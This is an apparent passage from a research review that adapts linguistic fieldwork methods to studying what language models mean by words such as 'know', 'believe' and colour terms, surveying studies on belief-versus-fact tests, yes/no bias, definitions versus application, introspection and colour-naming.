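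Asking about one sentence at a time worked less well than asking for a choice, and with the random symbols the results were close to chance. The "know" test asks about one sentence at a time. An investigator could instead show the model two versions of Priya's story and ask in which one it is more correct to say that she knows. This will probably give clearer answers, but it also makes the purpose of the test more obvious.

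*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that, on inferences like the one from "some" to "not all", nearly all its models scored better when they were asked questions than when they were scored by their probabilities. But it measures accuracy as the share of "true" responses, so a model biased toward answering "true" would score well.

Reading a model's probabilities and asking it questions may not measure the same thing. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and questions to understanding it. Production and understanding can differ even when an investigator tests both by asking questions. Zheng and colleagues described to several models a speaker, Robin, whose evidence shows that something is true but who believes that it is false. The models rated "it's true, but I don't believe it" as something Robin wouldn't say. But when asked what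 situations a person who said it could be in, the same models included Robin's. A disagreement between the two methods about "know" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one of them has failed.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

The best-known test of these words on models is KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. It puts true and false claims into different frames. Some questions ask whether a claim is true. Others have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Still others ask about somebody else's belief, such as Mary's.

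The published version covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results and classes GPT-4o (May 2024) and all later models as newer.

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true claims | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false claims | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging the user's belief when it is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
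| Drop in accuracy on somebody else's belief | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The paper's title suggests that models confuse belief with fact. The last two rows count against this as an account of what newer models mean by "believe". If these models took "believes" to mean "believes truly", they should have denied that Mary held a false belief about as often as they denied that the user did.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found a better explanation. They gave the first-person questions to ten open-weight models, replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions. In one case, the user supposed something false about the First Crusade, and the model checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user supposed it. It corrected the name of the pope and the religion of the Holy Land's rulers, then answered that the user did not suppose the claim.

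Nguyen and Salim then added a reminder that the model's job was "not fact checking". For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37%. The reminder raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a 2026 model, on false claims from 33% to 96%. A model that had the wrong concept of belief would be unlikely to improve so much from one added sentence. They didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so we don't know how often the newest of those still make the mistake.

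Their results also suggest a problem with the "know" test. When users said they were 0% to 80% confident of something, the five largest models confirmed their stated confidence at least 73% of the time, even when the claim was false. At 100% confidence, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. So models seem especially likely to fact-check a false claim held with complete confidence, and such a claim is one of the two contexts where the meanings of "know" differ. If the user says "I'm certain that X. Do I know that X?", a model that answers "no" may just be correcting X, but its answer would look the same as if it were using the truth meaning. It's safer to use stories about other people and invented facts, like Priya's bus.

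KaBLE can't be used to tell which of the two meanings of "know" a model uses, because Suzgun and colleagues scored "I know that X" only where X was true. Nguyen and Salim didn't include "know" among the 18 expressions they tried.

### Models that lean towards "yes" or "no"

A model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on "Do I believe that X?". Survey researchers have long had this problem with people, who tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this tendency has an effect of around 10%.

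In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported that three language models judged sentences inaccurately, gave unstable answers and were biased towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in 2024 that models do align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions. Pasternak lists their reply among the studies in which weaker models do much worse when asked for judgments than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to sentences.

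Both sides can be right about the same model. Suppose the score for "yes" is 3 higher than the score for "no" on a good sentence, and 1 higher on a bad one. The probability of "yes" is then 95% for the good sentence and 73% for the bad one. If the investigator counts only the most likely answers, the model accepts both sentences, but the probabilities still distinguish them. A constant lean towards "yes" adds the same amount to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores for each sentence, so it cancels when the investigator compares those differences. Pasternak scored his yes/no questions this way.

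The bias towards "yes" or "no" isn't always constant, though, and in recent models it may be towards "no". Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5, to questions about moral stories in six languages. They asked each question in two opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?". Suppose a model's replies imply that Finn did wrong 60% of the time with the first wording and 82% with the second. The average, 71%, is the judgment. The bias is half of the first figure minus the second, or −11 points, and a negative number means a bias towards "no".

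Huang and colleagues found an average bias of −11 points, and the bias was towards "no" for every model in every language. Their questions were about morality rather than grammar, so the result doesn't contradict the 2023 finding. But it means an investigator can't assume which way a model leans. For "know", they could ask both whether it is correct and whether it is incorrect to say that Priya knows.

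Researchers should avoid negative questions such as "Doesn't Priya know?". The model's opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of its sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% for plain questions. English speakers can also answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing.

Fieldworkers have practical ways to guard against a consultant who agrees too easily. Pasquereau, in *Semantic elicitation in the field*, describes preparing about five items where he expects one answer and five where he expects the other, then shuffling them with items for other hypotheses. When he asks about truth, he offers three responses: "true", "lie" and "not a lie but could be more specific". The third lets speakers object to a true sentence without calling it false. He also follows up on each answer, asking speakers to repeat a sentence they called true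 or explain what the lie is in one they called a lie. These methods are easy to use with a model, although its explanations need separate testing.

Pasquereau also challenges speakers' answers. He tested a verb form in Seri, a language of Mexico, using a sentence that meant "Maria wrote a letter". One speaker firmly rejected it, however much Pasquereau insisted and whatever context he offered. Later, in a group, somebody suggested that the letter might be so long that Maria wrote it in several stages. The speaker let out a long "Aaah" and accepted the sentence. This is good evidence about the verb because the speaker changed his answer in response to a new context after resisting insistence. With a model, too, the investigator should check that a relevant fact changes the answer and that insistence alone does not.

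### A model compared with a human consultant

In 2020, the linguist Kathryn Davidson proposed seven dimensions on which research can be more or less experimental, and Matthewson applied them to fieldwork. Language models differ from human consultants on most of these dimensions.

| Davidson's dimension | Human consultant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of speakers | Whoever is able and willing | A few models, with no population behind them |
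| Control of context | Usually good, but speakers remember earlier items | Each question can start from a blank conversation |
| Control of the sentence | Usually good | Complete |
| Control of responses | Possible, but may lose useful comments | Fixed answers, each with a probability |
| Numerical reporting | Often impractical | Easy |
| Statistical analysis | Usually too few judgments | Easy to do, harder to interpret |
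| Open procedures and data | Selected examples | Every prompt and reply, while the model is available |

An investigator can ask a model about Priya's true belief and her false one in separate, blank conversations, so that neither answer affects the other. This is an advantage over working with human speakers, who may work out what the investigator is studying and adopt a strategy. Pasquereau mixes his items partly to prevent this.

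But a new conversation doesn't erase what the model learned in training. Zheng and colleagues found that the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning about his paradox. In this, the models resembled consultants who had read the linguist's sources. Philosophers have also written a lot about "know", so the stories should be new and unlike the famous examples.

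Closed models also make studies harder to repeat. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed access to some of the probabilities their method requires.

Tonhauser's usual standard gives at most about 25 judgments for each hypothesis, far fewer than the 1.1 million. Unlimited trials help less than this difference suggests, because asking a model the same question again only shows how steady its answer is. Huang and colleagues therefore based their margins of error on variation between stories. Those margins apply to other stories of the same kind, but not to other models.

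Translating the questions doesn't provide new speakers either. Huang and colleagues compared answers from 48 combinations of model and language, after removing what the models had in common within each language. For 39 of the combinations, the most similar answers came from the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

Different models aren't independent speakers, since developers train them on much of the same public text. If three models agree about "know", that is weaker evidence about English than agreement between three people who learned the word separately. To find out what "know" means in English, an investigator would still have to ask English speakers. The shared training text doesn't matter if the investigator only wants to find out what one model means by "know". Matthewson regards a single speaker's grammar as a proper object of study, and a single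 model's concept can be studied in the same way.

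## Translations, definitions and a speaker's own explanations

An investigator could ask a model to define "know" instead of using the stories about Priya, just as a linguist could ask a consultant what a word means or how to say it in English. Linguists routinely ask for translations, but Matthewson warned in 2004 that a translation is "a clue rather than a result", and AnderBois and Henderson repeat the warning.

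### What a translation can hide

Anyone who infers a word's meaning from a translation assumes that a sentence and its translation mean the same thing. In *Elicitation* (2016), a handout for a field methods class, Erlewine takes this working assumption from Deal and warns that it isn't always true. In *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014), Deal traces the failures to differences between languages in what is possible and practical to say. For instance, Nez Perce has no exact translation of "you don't have to go", so whatever a speaker offers must mean something a little different.

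A translation can also be less specific than the original. Abramovitz and Močnik's *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork* gives an example from Slovenian, which has one verb form for two people arguing and another for three. English speakers would say "they are arguing" for both. A linguist who counted each translation as a separate meaning would conclude that English "they" is ambiguous between two people and three, when it doesn't specify the number.

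Abramovitz and Močnik had a harder case in Koryak, a language of north-eastern Russia with several hundred speakers. Depending on the sentence, the verb *ivək* can translate as "say", "think", "allow for the possibility", "hope", "fear" or "wish". Their consultants seemed uncomfortable with ordinary judgments in context, so the linguists described a situation, gave a Koryak sentence and a Russian one, and asked whether the Koryak sentence could express the same thought as the Russian one. For somebody waiting for an exam result, speakers accepted a sentence with *ivək* as a match for "I hope that I did well on the test". They consistently rejected some other matches, such as "know", so they weren't just agreeing with every pairing.

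Even so, Abramovitz and Močnik don't think that *ivək* means "hope" or "wish". The "wish" reading appears only when the other verb in the sentence carries a special marking, which suggests that the marking adds the wishing. They propose that an unpronounced element adds the "hope" meaning, though that is harder to check. On their account, the verb itself covers only saying and thinking, with varying strength. The evidence for the weak end of that range is that speakers accepted "Hewngyto *ivək* that it is raining, but also *ivək* that it is not raining", which makes sense if he merely allows for both possibilities. They rejected the same sentence with the ordinary Koryak verb for "believe".

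### Why linguists don't ask what a word means

Speakers tended to give a word-for-word translation when Abramovitz and Močnik asked whether two sentences had the same "meaning" rather than whether they expressed the same "thought".

Erlewine lists other questions to avoid, such as "Is that a past tense verb?" and "Can you think of a situation where this might be true?", because they require the speaker to do the linguist's analysis. People can use a word well without having a theory of it, and a consultant who offers one may be wrong. Erlewine advises writing the theory down, thanking the consultant and treating it as one more clue. Erlewine also advises against asking for translations of words like "all" and "the", and prefers "would you ever say...?" to "can I say...?", since a speaker may say yes to the second out of politeness.

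Other linguists get more from speakers' explanations. Dingemanse (2015), in *Folk definitions in linguistic fieldwork*, recommends recording and analysing consultants' informal spoken paraphrases, including their gestures. He demonstrates this with ideophones, vivid words that depict a sensation or movement and are notoriously hard to study by traditional methods. This is compatible with Matthewson's rule if linguists treat the paraphrases as data to analyse, not as the analysis. Deal's consultants also gave useful explanations, but they were commenting on one sentence in one situation, which is much easier than defining a suffix.

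### Which language to describe the context in

A linguist also has to describe each context in some language, and the wrong choice can spoil the test. Yucatec Maya has two ways to say "I think it's going to rain", which differ only in whether "think" has the ending *-e'*. Speakers translating the sentence from Spanish used the two about equally often, and earlier linguists had treated the ending as more or less optional. AnderBois suspected that it puts the thinking in the background, as in "It's going to rain, I think". If so, the form with the ending should be a good answer to "Is it going to rain?" and the form without it should be a good answer to "Do you think it's going to rain?".

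He put both questions, in Spanish, to seven students who spoke Maya and Spanish natively. When he asked which reply was best, they agreed almost unanimously with the prediction. When he asked whether each reply was natural, some of them accepted both replies to both questions. Translation had not revealed the difference at all, and asking about each reply separately revealed it only in some speakers.

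The test would not have worked in Maya. "Do you think it's going to rain?" has to use one of the two forms, so the context would have contained the ending being tested. A speaker might also have repeated the form used in the question, which would have looked the same as a confirmed prediction. AnderBois and Henderson cite a similar problem in Gĩkũyũ, a language of Kenya with different past tenses for earlier today, recently and long ago. The linguist Seth Cable wanted to find out which tense speakers use when they don't know when a friend bought his television. He had to describe the situation in English, because the Gĩkũyũ verb for "bought" would have indicated when it happened.

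Researchers also have reasons to use the consultant's own language. Doing so tends to bring out more comments in that language, and one of Henderson's Kaqchikel consultants in Guatemala disliked Spanish so much that working in it would have been impossible. AnderBois and Henderson therefore don't recommend either language in general, but ask researchers to report which one they used and why.

The warning about repetition applies even more strongly to a language model, because it learned to write by predicting what comes next in a text. A story that tests "know" shouldn't use "knows", "found out" or "realised" to describe Priya.

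### A second language for a model

Spanish was useful in the Maya study because AnderBois understood it independently and because its speakers don't have to mark the distinction he was testing. An investigator studying a model could look for something that meets the same two conditions.

**Another human language.** Telling Priya's story in Spanish and then asking about the English word "know" would prevent the model from simply copying a word. The Spanish wouldn't provide independent evidence, because one network processes both languages. But the same is true of a bilingual person, and AnderBois didn't need his students' Spanish to be independent of their Maya, because he used it only to set up the context. Another human language works for that purpose if the model understands it well.

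Some models accept images, so a researcher could present the context as a picture instead of describing it in words. AnderBois and Henderson point out that a picture forces the researcher to include details that a description could leave out, and that it shows mental states badly. A drawing of Priya at the bus stop can't easily show that she is sure of the time. Viewers may also not treat the scene as real. One speaker of Desano, an Amazonian language, described videos using the marker for things learned from others, despite having just watched the events. Pictures should work better for a word like "cup".

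A few lines of code could set the bus's departure to 10:15 and the time Priya read to 10:40. These facts are exact, and a computer can check them. But the program also needs a number for how sure Priya is. If that number is labelled "confidence", the model is interpreting an English word again, but with a label like *x*, nothing connects the number with a mind.

Suppose a program simulates a bus company and records the real timetable, what each passenger has read and how much each would bet on it. The investigator tells the model to message every passenger who doesn't know when the last bus leaves. If the model's "know" requires truth, it should message those who are confidently wrong. If confidence and good grounds are enough, it should skip them and message those who are right but unsure. However, a helpful model might message anybody who is about to miss the bus, whatever it means by "know".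 The investigator could add a task where being helpful gives the model no reason to favour either group, such as sending a questionnaire to the passengers who do know.

The simulation comes closest to what is needed, because the investigator can read the model's answer from its actions and get the facts from the program. But the instruction is still in English, and requiring a tool call may affect what the model does, as it did with Jaipersaud and Creager's model.

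### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Asking a model to define a word takes less care than setting up contexts, but the model may define the word correctly and still misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models apply words as they define them. They used 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but sometimes failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, then filled a gap in one with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

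Their explanation starts from human exams. An interpretation of a concept is a function that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on them matches it everywhere. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define the word wrongly as well as write bad haikus, so a correct definition rules out that mistake. A model may have misunderstandings that no person has. If it matches *f*\* on the keystone but differs elsewhere, it has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of the Russian legend. In fieldwork terms, asking for a definition distinguishes between the meanings people might give a word, but perhaps not between those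 a model might.

Mancoridis and colleagues used the first three tests below to check how a model applied each concept it had defined correctly. The last two tests compare each model only with itself, and add two small reasoning models from OpenAI. Some of the published rates are doubled so that 1 means random guessing. The right-hand columns show the rates without doubling.

| Test | Published rate | Share of failures | Range across models |
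|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 28% | 24–33% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit something into an example or a non-example | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |
| Recognise its own examples and non-examples | 0.22 | 11% | 2–32% |
| Grade its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% | 18–43% |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The objection is fair for classification, where a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that models were wrong more than half the time. But the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled, so it understates them.

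The post's more serious objection is that nobody gave people the same tests. Students memorise definitions for exams and then fail to apply them, so it isn't obvious that the same pattern in models is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", as Mancoridis and colleagues put it. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but those examples can't show how often people would fail. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models, and still counts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

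Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model had to invent a game in which a player's first action had a specified probability at equilibrium, or a table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory but only 17% of those in literary technique, possibly because of poor arithmetic. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so its writing score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

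The self-grading test has a different weakness. It may count a slip in reasoning as a misunderstanding of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call its result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because if a model rejects its own answer, it must have been wrong either when answering or when grading. In their example, Claude is asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins" but does not accept that answer when grading it. The error may be a slip in counting generations rather than a wrong idea of what a cousin is.

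The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to those of late 2026. For studying a word's meaning, the most useful result probably comes from the test on a model's own examples. GPT-4o's answers conflicted with each other about 32% of the time, which suggests that it had no stable concept to describe for at least some of the words. For OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, the rate was only about 2%.

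A model can use a word consistently but incorrectly. If it always wrote haikus with 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, it could still recognise all its own haikus. On the psychological biases, R1 never disagreed with its own examples, but it disagreed with the majority of three psychologists on about 41% of judgments about Reddit posts. It may have had stable concepts that differed from theirs, or its own examples may have been much clearer than the posts. In the second case, it would be consistent on easy cases and unreliable on hard ones. Giving it reworded versions of the same posts would help to distinguish these explanations. If it repeated its judgments, they would be evidence of what it means by "catastrophizing", even where an English speaker would call them mistakes.

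### Whether a model has inside knowledge of its own words

A consultant's report that a sentence sounds odd is valuable because the consultant is in a special position to make it. A model might not be in such a position. When it labels a sentence ungrammatical, it could be drawing on the same knowledge it uses to write, or repeating what any model with similar training would output.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether models' answers about language reflect inside knowledge of themselves. They asked 21 open-weight models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to the same material. Models often answered correctly, but that alone isn't evidence of inside knowledge, so the researchers checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities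 better than they predicted those of another, nearly identical model. They found no evidence of such an advantage.

This result may be correct without settling the matter. If answering questions and assigning probabilities draw on different abilities, as Pasternak suggests, a model could report accurately on one and not the other. And the study covered grammar and word prediction, not what words mean.

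A later experiment, however, found that a model had some access to its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This access is unreliable, and noticing a concept that a researcher has inserted is very different from knowing how one applies a word.

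Song and colleagues' comparison would also work for definitions. Suppose a model defines "know" as "believe truly and with good grounds". Because the model was trained on a great many English texts, this is good evidence of how such texts define the word, and a sensible candidate meaning to test. To find out whether it describes the model's own use, the investigator can ask several people to apply the definition to new stories like Priya's, count how often they match the model's judgments, and then do the same with a dictionary's definition and one from a different model. If the model's own definition predicts its judgments no better than the others do, it contains no detectable inside knowledge. An invented word that researchers have trained into a model would make a cleaner test, because the model would have no dictionary entry to repeat.

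## Mapping a word's boundary and counting its meanings

Translations and definitions explain a word with other words. Linguists can also map a word's extension more directly, by showing speakers pictures, video clips or objects and recording which ones they use the word for. Majid explains how in *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*.

Majid's simplest example is a language whose grammar distinguishes one, two, a few and many. To find out what "a few" covers, a linguist draws different numbers of objects and asks several speakers to describe each picture. Their answers show whether "a few" can include two, at what number "many" begins, and how much the speakers agree.

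The meaning of most words depends on more than one dimension, and the linguist has to choose which ones to vary. Studies of other languages and recordings of the language itself can suggest some. When Majid's group studied verbs for cutting and breaking, they also looked at the mistakes children make. They suspected that children confuse breaking with opening because the events seem alike. If so, some languages might use one verb for both. So the group treated opening and peeling as possible neighbours of breaking when they chose their video clips.

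Speakers should describe the items freely before the linguist asks which other words would fit, because that question makes people reflect on their language instead of using it. William Labov showed people drawings of cups and mugs. Their free descriptions formed a very regular pattern, but their judgments about whether "cup" or "mug" fitted each drawing were much messier. Naming 60 items takes about 15 minutes, and people get bored or repeat themselves if the set is much larger. Afterwards, the linguist sorts the items by the word each speaker used.

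Speakers can also misread a picture. One widely used drawing shows an apple inside a ring. A speaker who takes the ring for a plate will say the apple is "on" it, and the linguist may wrongly conclude that the language divides "in" from "on" in an unusual place.

### The World Color Survey

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay reported that the basic colour words of 20 languages all drew on the same eleven categories, and that languages acquire words for these categories in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that they had tested only one speaker of some languages, and that all the speakers knew English and did the tests around San Francisco. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes the much larger study that followed. Fieldworkers collected colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, averaging 24 speakers per language, in the places where the languages were spoken.

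The survey used 330 colour chips. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, and the other ten ran from white through grey to black. Every speaker saw the chips one at a time, in the same shuffled order, and gave a short name for each. They then looked at the whole set and picked the best example of each word. The survey collected roughly 870,000 names in total.

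The anthropologist John Lucy objected that researchers in this tradition decide for themselves which "colour" a foreign category counts as, so they are bound to find universal categories. Kay and Terry Regier answered with a statistical test. For each word, they calculated the average position of the chips that speakers used it for. They then shifted each language's whole map around the circle of hues by a random amount, and repeated this 1,000 times. Shifting preserves the number and sizes of a language's categories but removes any agreement between languages about where they are. The real averages clustered more tightly than those in any of the 1,000 shifted versions. Some agreement between languages is therefore real, although Kay and Cook note that a few languages don't fit the pattern.

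### Colour chips for language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave the same 330 chips to 39 models, either as pictures or as sRGB coordinates, the red, green and blue values computers use for colours. The models had to name each chip using a fixed list of English colour words. None of them reproduced the English map exactly, though Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came close. Two others, from the Olmo and Qwen families, produced maps closer to those of some small languages in the World Color Survey than to the English one.

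The models' training data may have included the answers, since web pages are full of colour codes next to colour names and researchers have published the survey's maps. One of Imel and Zaslavsky's own checks makes this worry more serious. They converted the chips to CIELAB, a coordinate system whose distances match the differences people see much better than sRGB distances do. This should have helped, or at least done no harm, if the models' colour words depended on something like human colour space, but all the models did badly. Pictures didn't improve the larger models' results either, and sometimes made them worse.

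To keep the models from relying on memorised maps, Imel and Zaslavsky tested four of the larger ones with invented words in place of the English ones. They assigned the words to the chips at random, showed a model a sample of the pairs, and had it label all 330 chips. A sample of those labels became the examples for the next round, as when one generation learns a language from another. They never mentioned colour in the prompts and described the items only as having "features".

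The random maps became more regular and more like those of human languages, mostly within about four rounds. They also became more efficient in the information-theoretic sense. Complexity is the information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, *I*(*M*;*W*). If all the chips are equally likely and each always gets the same word, a vocabulary of two words that each cover half the chips has a complexity of 1 bit, and one of four words that each cover a quarter has 2 bits. Accuracy is the information the word gives a listener about the actual colour, *I*(*W*;*U*). For a given weight β on accuracy, the most efficient vocabulary minimises *I*(*M*;*W*) − β*I*(*W*;*U*). Human colour vocabularies come close to this limit at many levels of complexity. Gemini's invented vocabularies did too, while the other three models ended up with simpler ones.

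No model could have copied these maps from its training data, because the words didn't exist. But the models may have recognised the numbers as colours. Imel and Zaslavsky also tried the method with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini did poorly when it received the circles as pairs of numbers, and they suggest this is because no text online links such numbers to anything visible. By the same reasoning, it probably succeeded with the colour coordinates partly because text does link those to colours. When Gemini saw pictures of the circles instead, it formed compact categories. The experiments are fairly good evidence that Gemini tends to sort things into compact groups, but they reveal little about what it means by the English word "green".

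Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six smaller models that accept pictures. The models matched human names 83% to 100% of the time on the 111 colour chips where people agree most, but on all 330 chips they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time. Like the ordinary list of harmful requests, the easy chips do little to distinguish candidate meanings, since almost any candidate meaning of "green" fits a typical green. GLM4.1V got all 111 right but agreed with the colour-naming models on only about 77% of the full set. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the colour-naming models, because the comparison on the full set didn't use people.

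The six models also differed in ways that a fixed list of words would have hidden. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues let them answer with any name, GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" and "dark blue". The researchers asked about each of 957 colours 100 times. GLM4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one colour all 100 times, and Qwen2.5 had two.

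People disagree with each other about colours, so a model shouldn't have to match everybody. A good baseline is how often one person departs from the consensus of the others. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) uses this baseline to compare 162 models with people on the colours they associate with 100 words. Many of the models' results were still worse than the baseline.

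An investigator can also test whether a model's internal activations reflect the relations between colours. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, fed six models colour descriptions such as "dark green" and compared the distances between their activations with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were between 0 and 0.2. They were highest in the early and middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. The activation distances for different languages matched each other better, at 0.15 to 0.7. So the models' arrangement of colour phrases is partly shared between languages but doesn't closely resemble human colour vision.

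Probes on the best layers still classified colours with up to 96.7% accuracy, so the models do have information about colour. A probe can pick out the few directions that matter for colour, whereas a distance between whole sets of activations is affected by every difference between two phrases, including their length and grammar. Some descriptions were also figurative, such as "garden's darkest night", which gives a model much to represent besides colour.

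### Pictures of "in" and "on"

The drawing of the apple and the ring comes from a set of 71 pictures that Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson made in 1992 to explore the limits of words like "in" and "on". In *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) gave the set to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to label each picture as a native speaker would, in 23 languages. For seven of those languages, they had labels from at least 13 people per language. On average across the seven, Gemini's label matched at least one person's for 91% of the pictures, and about 48% of speakers gave the same label as the model.

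They then removed the pictures and ran the test again. The two figures were 90% and 49%.

Gemini could label the scenes without pictures because the document also named the two objects in each scene, such as "cup" and "table", and the prompt listed the English word for every scene, or the Chinese word when the target language was English. Naming the objects is sensible because it keeps anyone from mistaking the ring for a plate, but it also let the model work from "cup, table, on". The prompt included an instruction not to translate, but a high score doesn't show that the model followed this instruction. Published labels may also have helped, but Li and colleagues didn't test for that. They were less concerned with how the model produced its labels than with whether the labels were good enough to help choose pictures and languages for later studies with people.

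The errors look like those of a translator with a small vocabulary. Gemini used Spanish *en*, which can mean "in", "on" or "at", for 41 of the 71 pictures. Spanish speakers often said something more specific for these, such as *sobre* for a cup on a table. For 15 pictures, Gemini gave a Korean ending meaning roughly "at", which no Korean speaker in the data had used by itself. Korean speakers often used verbs instead, such as "fitted on" for a ring on a finger.

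A better test would use some of the new scenes Li and colleagues designed, such as a fish outside its bowl. The investigator would leave out the English words and compare the model's labels with and without the picture. Given only "fish" and "bowl", a model would probably guess "in", so a correct answer would have to come from the picture.

### What a grid can't show

The 330 chips vary in hue and lightness, but every coloured chip is as saturated as it can be, so they can't show whether a word excludes dull colours. Some languages have colour words that also carry information about texture or succulence, so a fresh stalk and a dry one of the same hue might get different words. Paint chips can't show that either. Majid points out that such words still cover orderly regions of hue and lightness, so a linguist could draw a neat map of one and never suspect that it was incomplete.

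Spatial grids have similar gaps. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) covers front, back, left and right, and notes that Guugu Yimidhirr speakers use only compass directions. A picture of a boy behind a chair doesn't show which way is north, so a speaker couldn't tell which compass word applies.

With a model, an investigator also has to consider how each item is written, a problem that doesn't arise when people are shown colour chips. Imel and Zaslavsky's models used colour words differently depending on the notation for the same colour. An investigator who built a grid for "harmful" might vary how much damage a request could cause, whether the developer's policy forbids it and how alarming it sounds. If the model's boundary also depended on the language of the request, a grid written entirely in English would miss this, and the resulting map would still look complete.

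The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this problem has no natural end. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Suppose the date is the start of 2030, and a linguist in 2026 wants to know whether an unfamiliar word means "green" or "grue".

| Object | First examined | If the word means "green" | If the word means "grue" |
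|---|---|---|---|
| Green chip | 2026 | yes | yes |
| Blue chip | 2026 | no | no |
| Green stone, still underground | 2031 | yes | no |
| Blue stone, still underground | 2031 | no | yes |

All 330 chips belong in the first two rows, and so would 3,000 more. The linguist can separate the two meanings only by describing one of the buried stones and asking whether the word would apply to it. Answers that fit "green" rule out this version of "grue", but not one that switches in 2040 or one that depends on where the stone is.

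Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" doesn't, since this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date.

Another reply appeals to the shape of the categories. Kay and Cook report that colour words tend to cover convex regions, meaning that if a word covers two colours, it also covers every colour between them. "Grue" doesn't fit this pattern when time is included as a dimension. A barely green chip from 2026 and a deep blue stone from 2031 are both grue, but a light blue object from 2028 lies between them and isn't. Yet this reply also depends on the starting point, because "grue" is convex on a chart whose axis runs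 from grue to bleen instead of from green to blue.

Goodman's solution was to favor "green" over "grue" because people have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue" that way. Linguists can rely on sharing such habits with their consultants, but they need evidence that a model shares them too. The compact categories that Gemini formed are some evidence of this for the dimensions Imel and Zaslavsky varied, but not for other dimensions.

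### One meaning or two

Linguists also use "grue" for a word, found in many languages, that covers both green and blue. An English speaker might report that such a word has two meanings, much as a linguist could take Nez Perce *o'qa* to mean both "can" and "should". Mapping which color chips the word covers can't show whether it has one general meaning or two separate ones, because both would cover the same chips.

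One test of whether a word has two meanings is whether a speaker can affirm and deny it of the same thing without contradiction. Quine pointed out that dark feathers are light and not light, because "light" can mean either "not heavy" or "pale". If the colour word "grue" had separate meanings for green and blue, a speaker could likewise say that a leaf is grue (green) but not grue (blue), which would be a contradiction if the word had one general meaning covering both colours.

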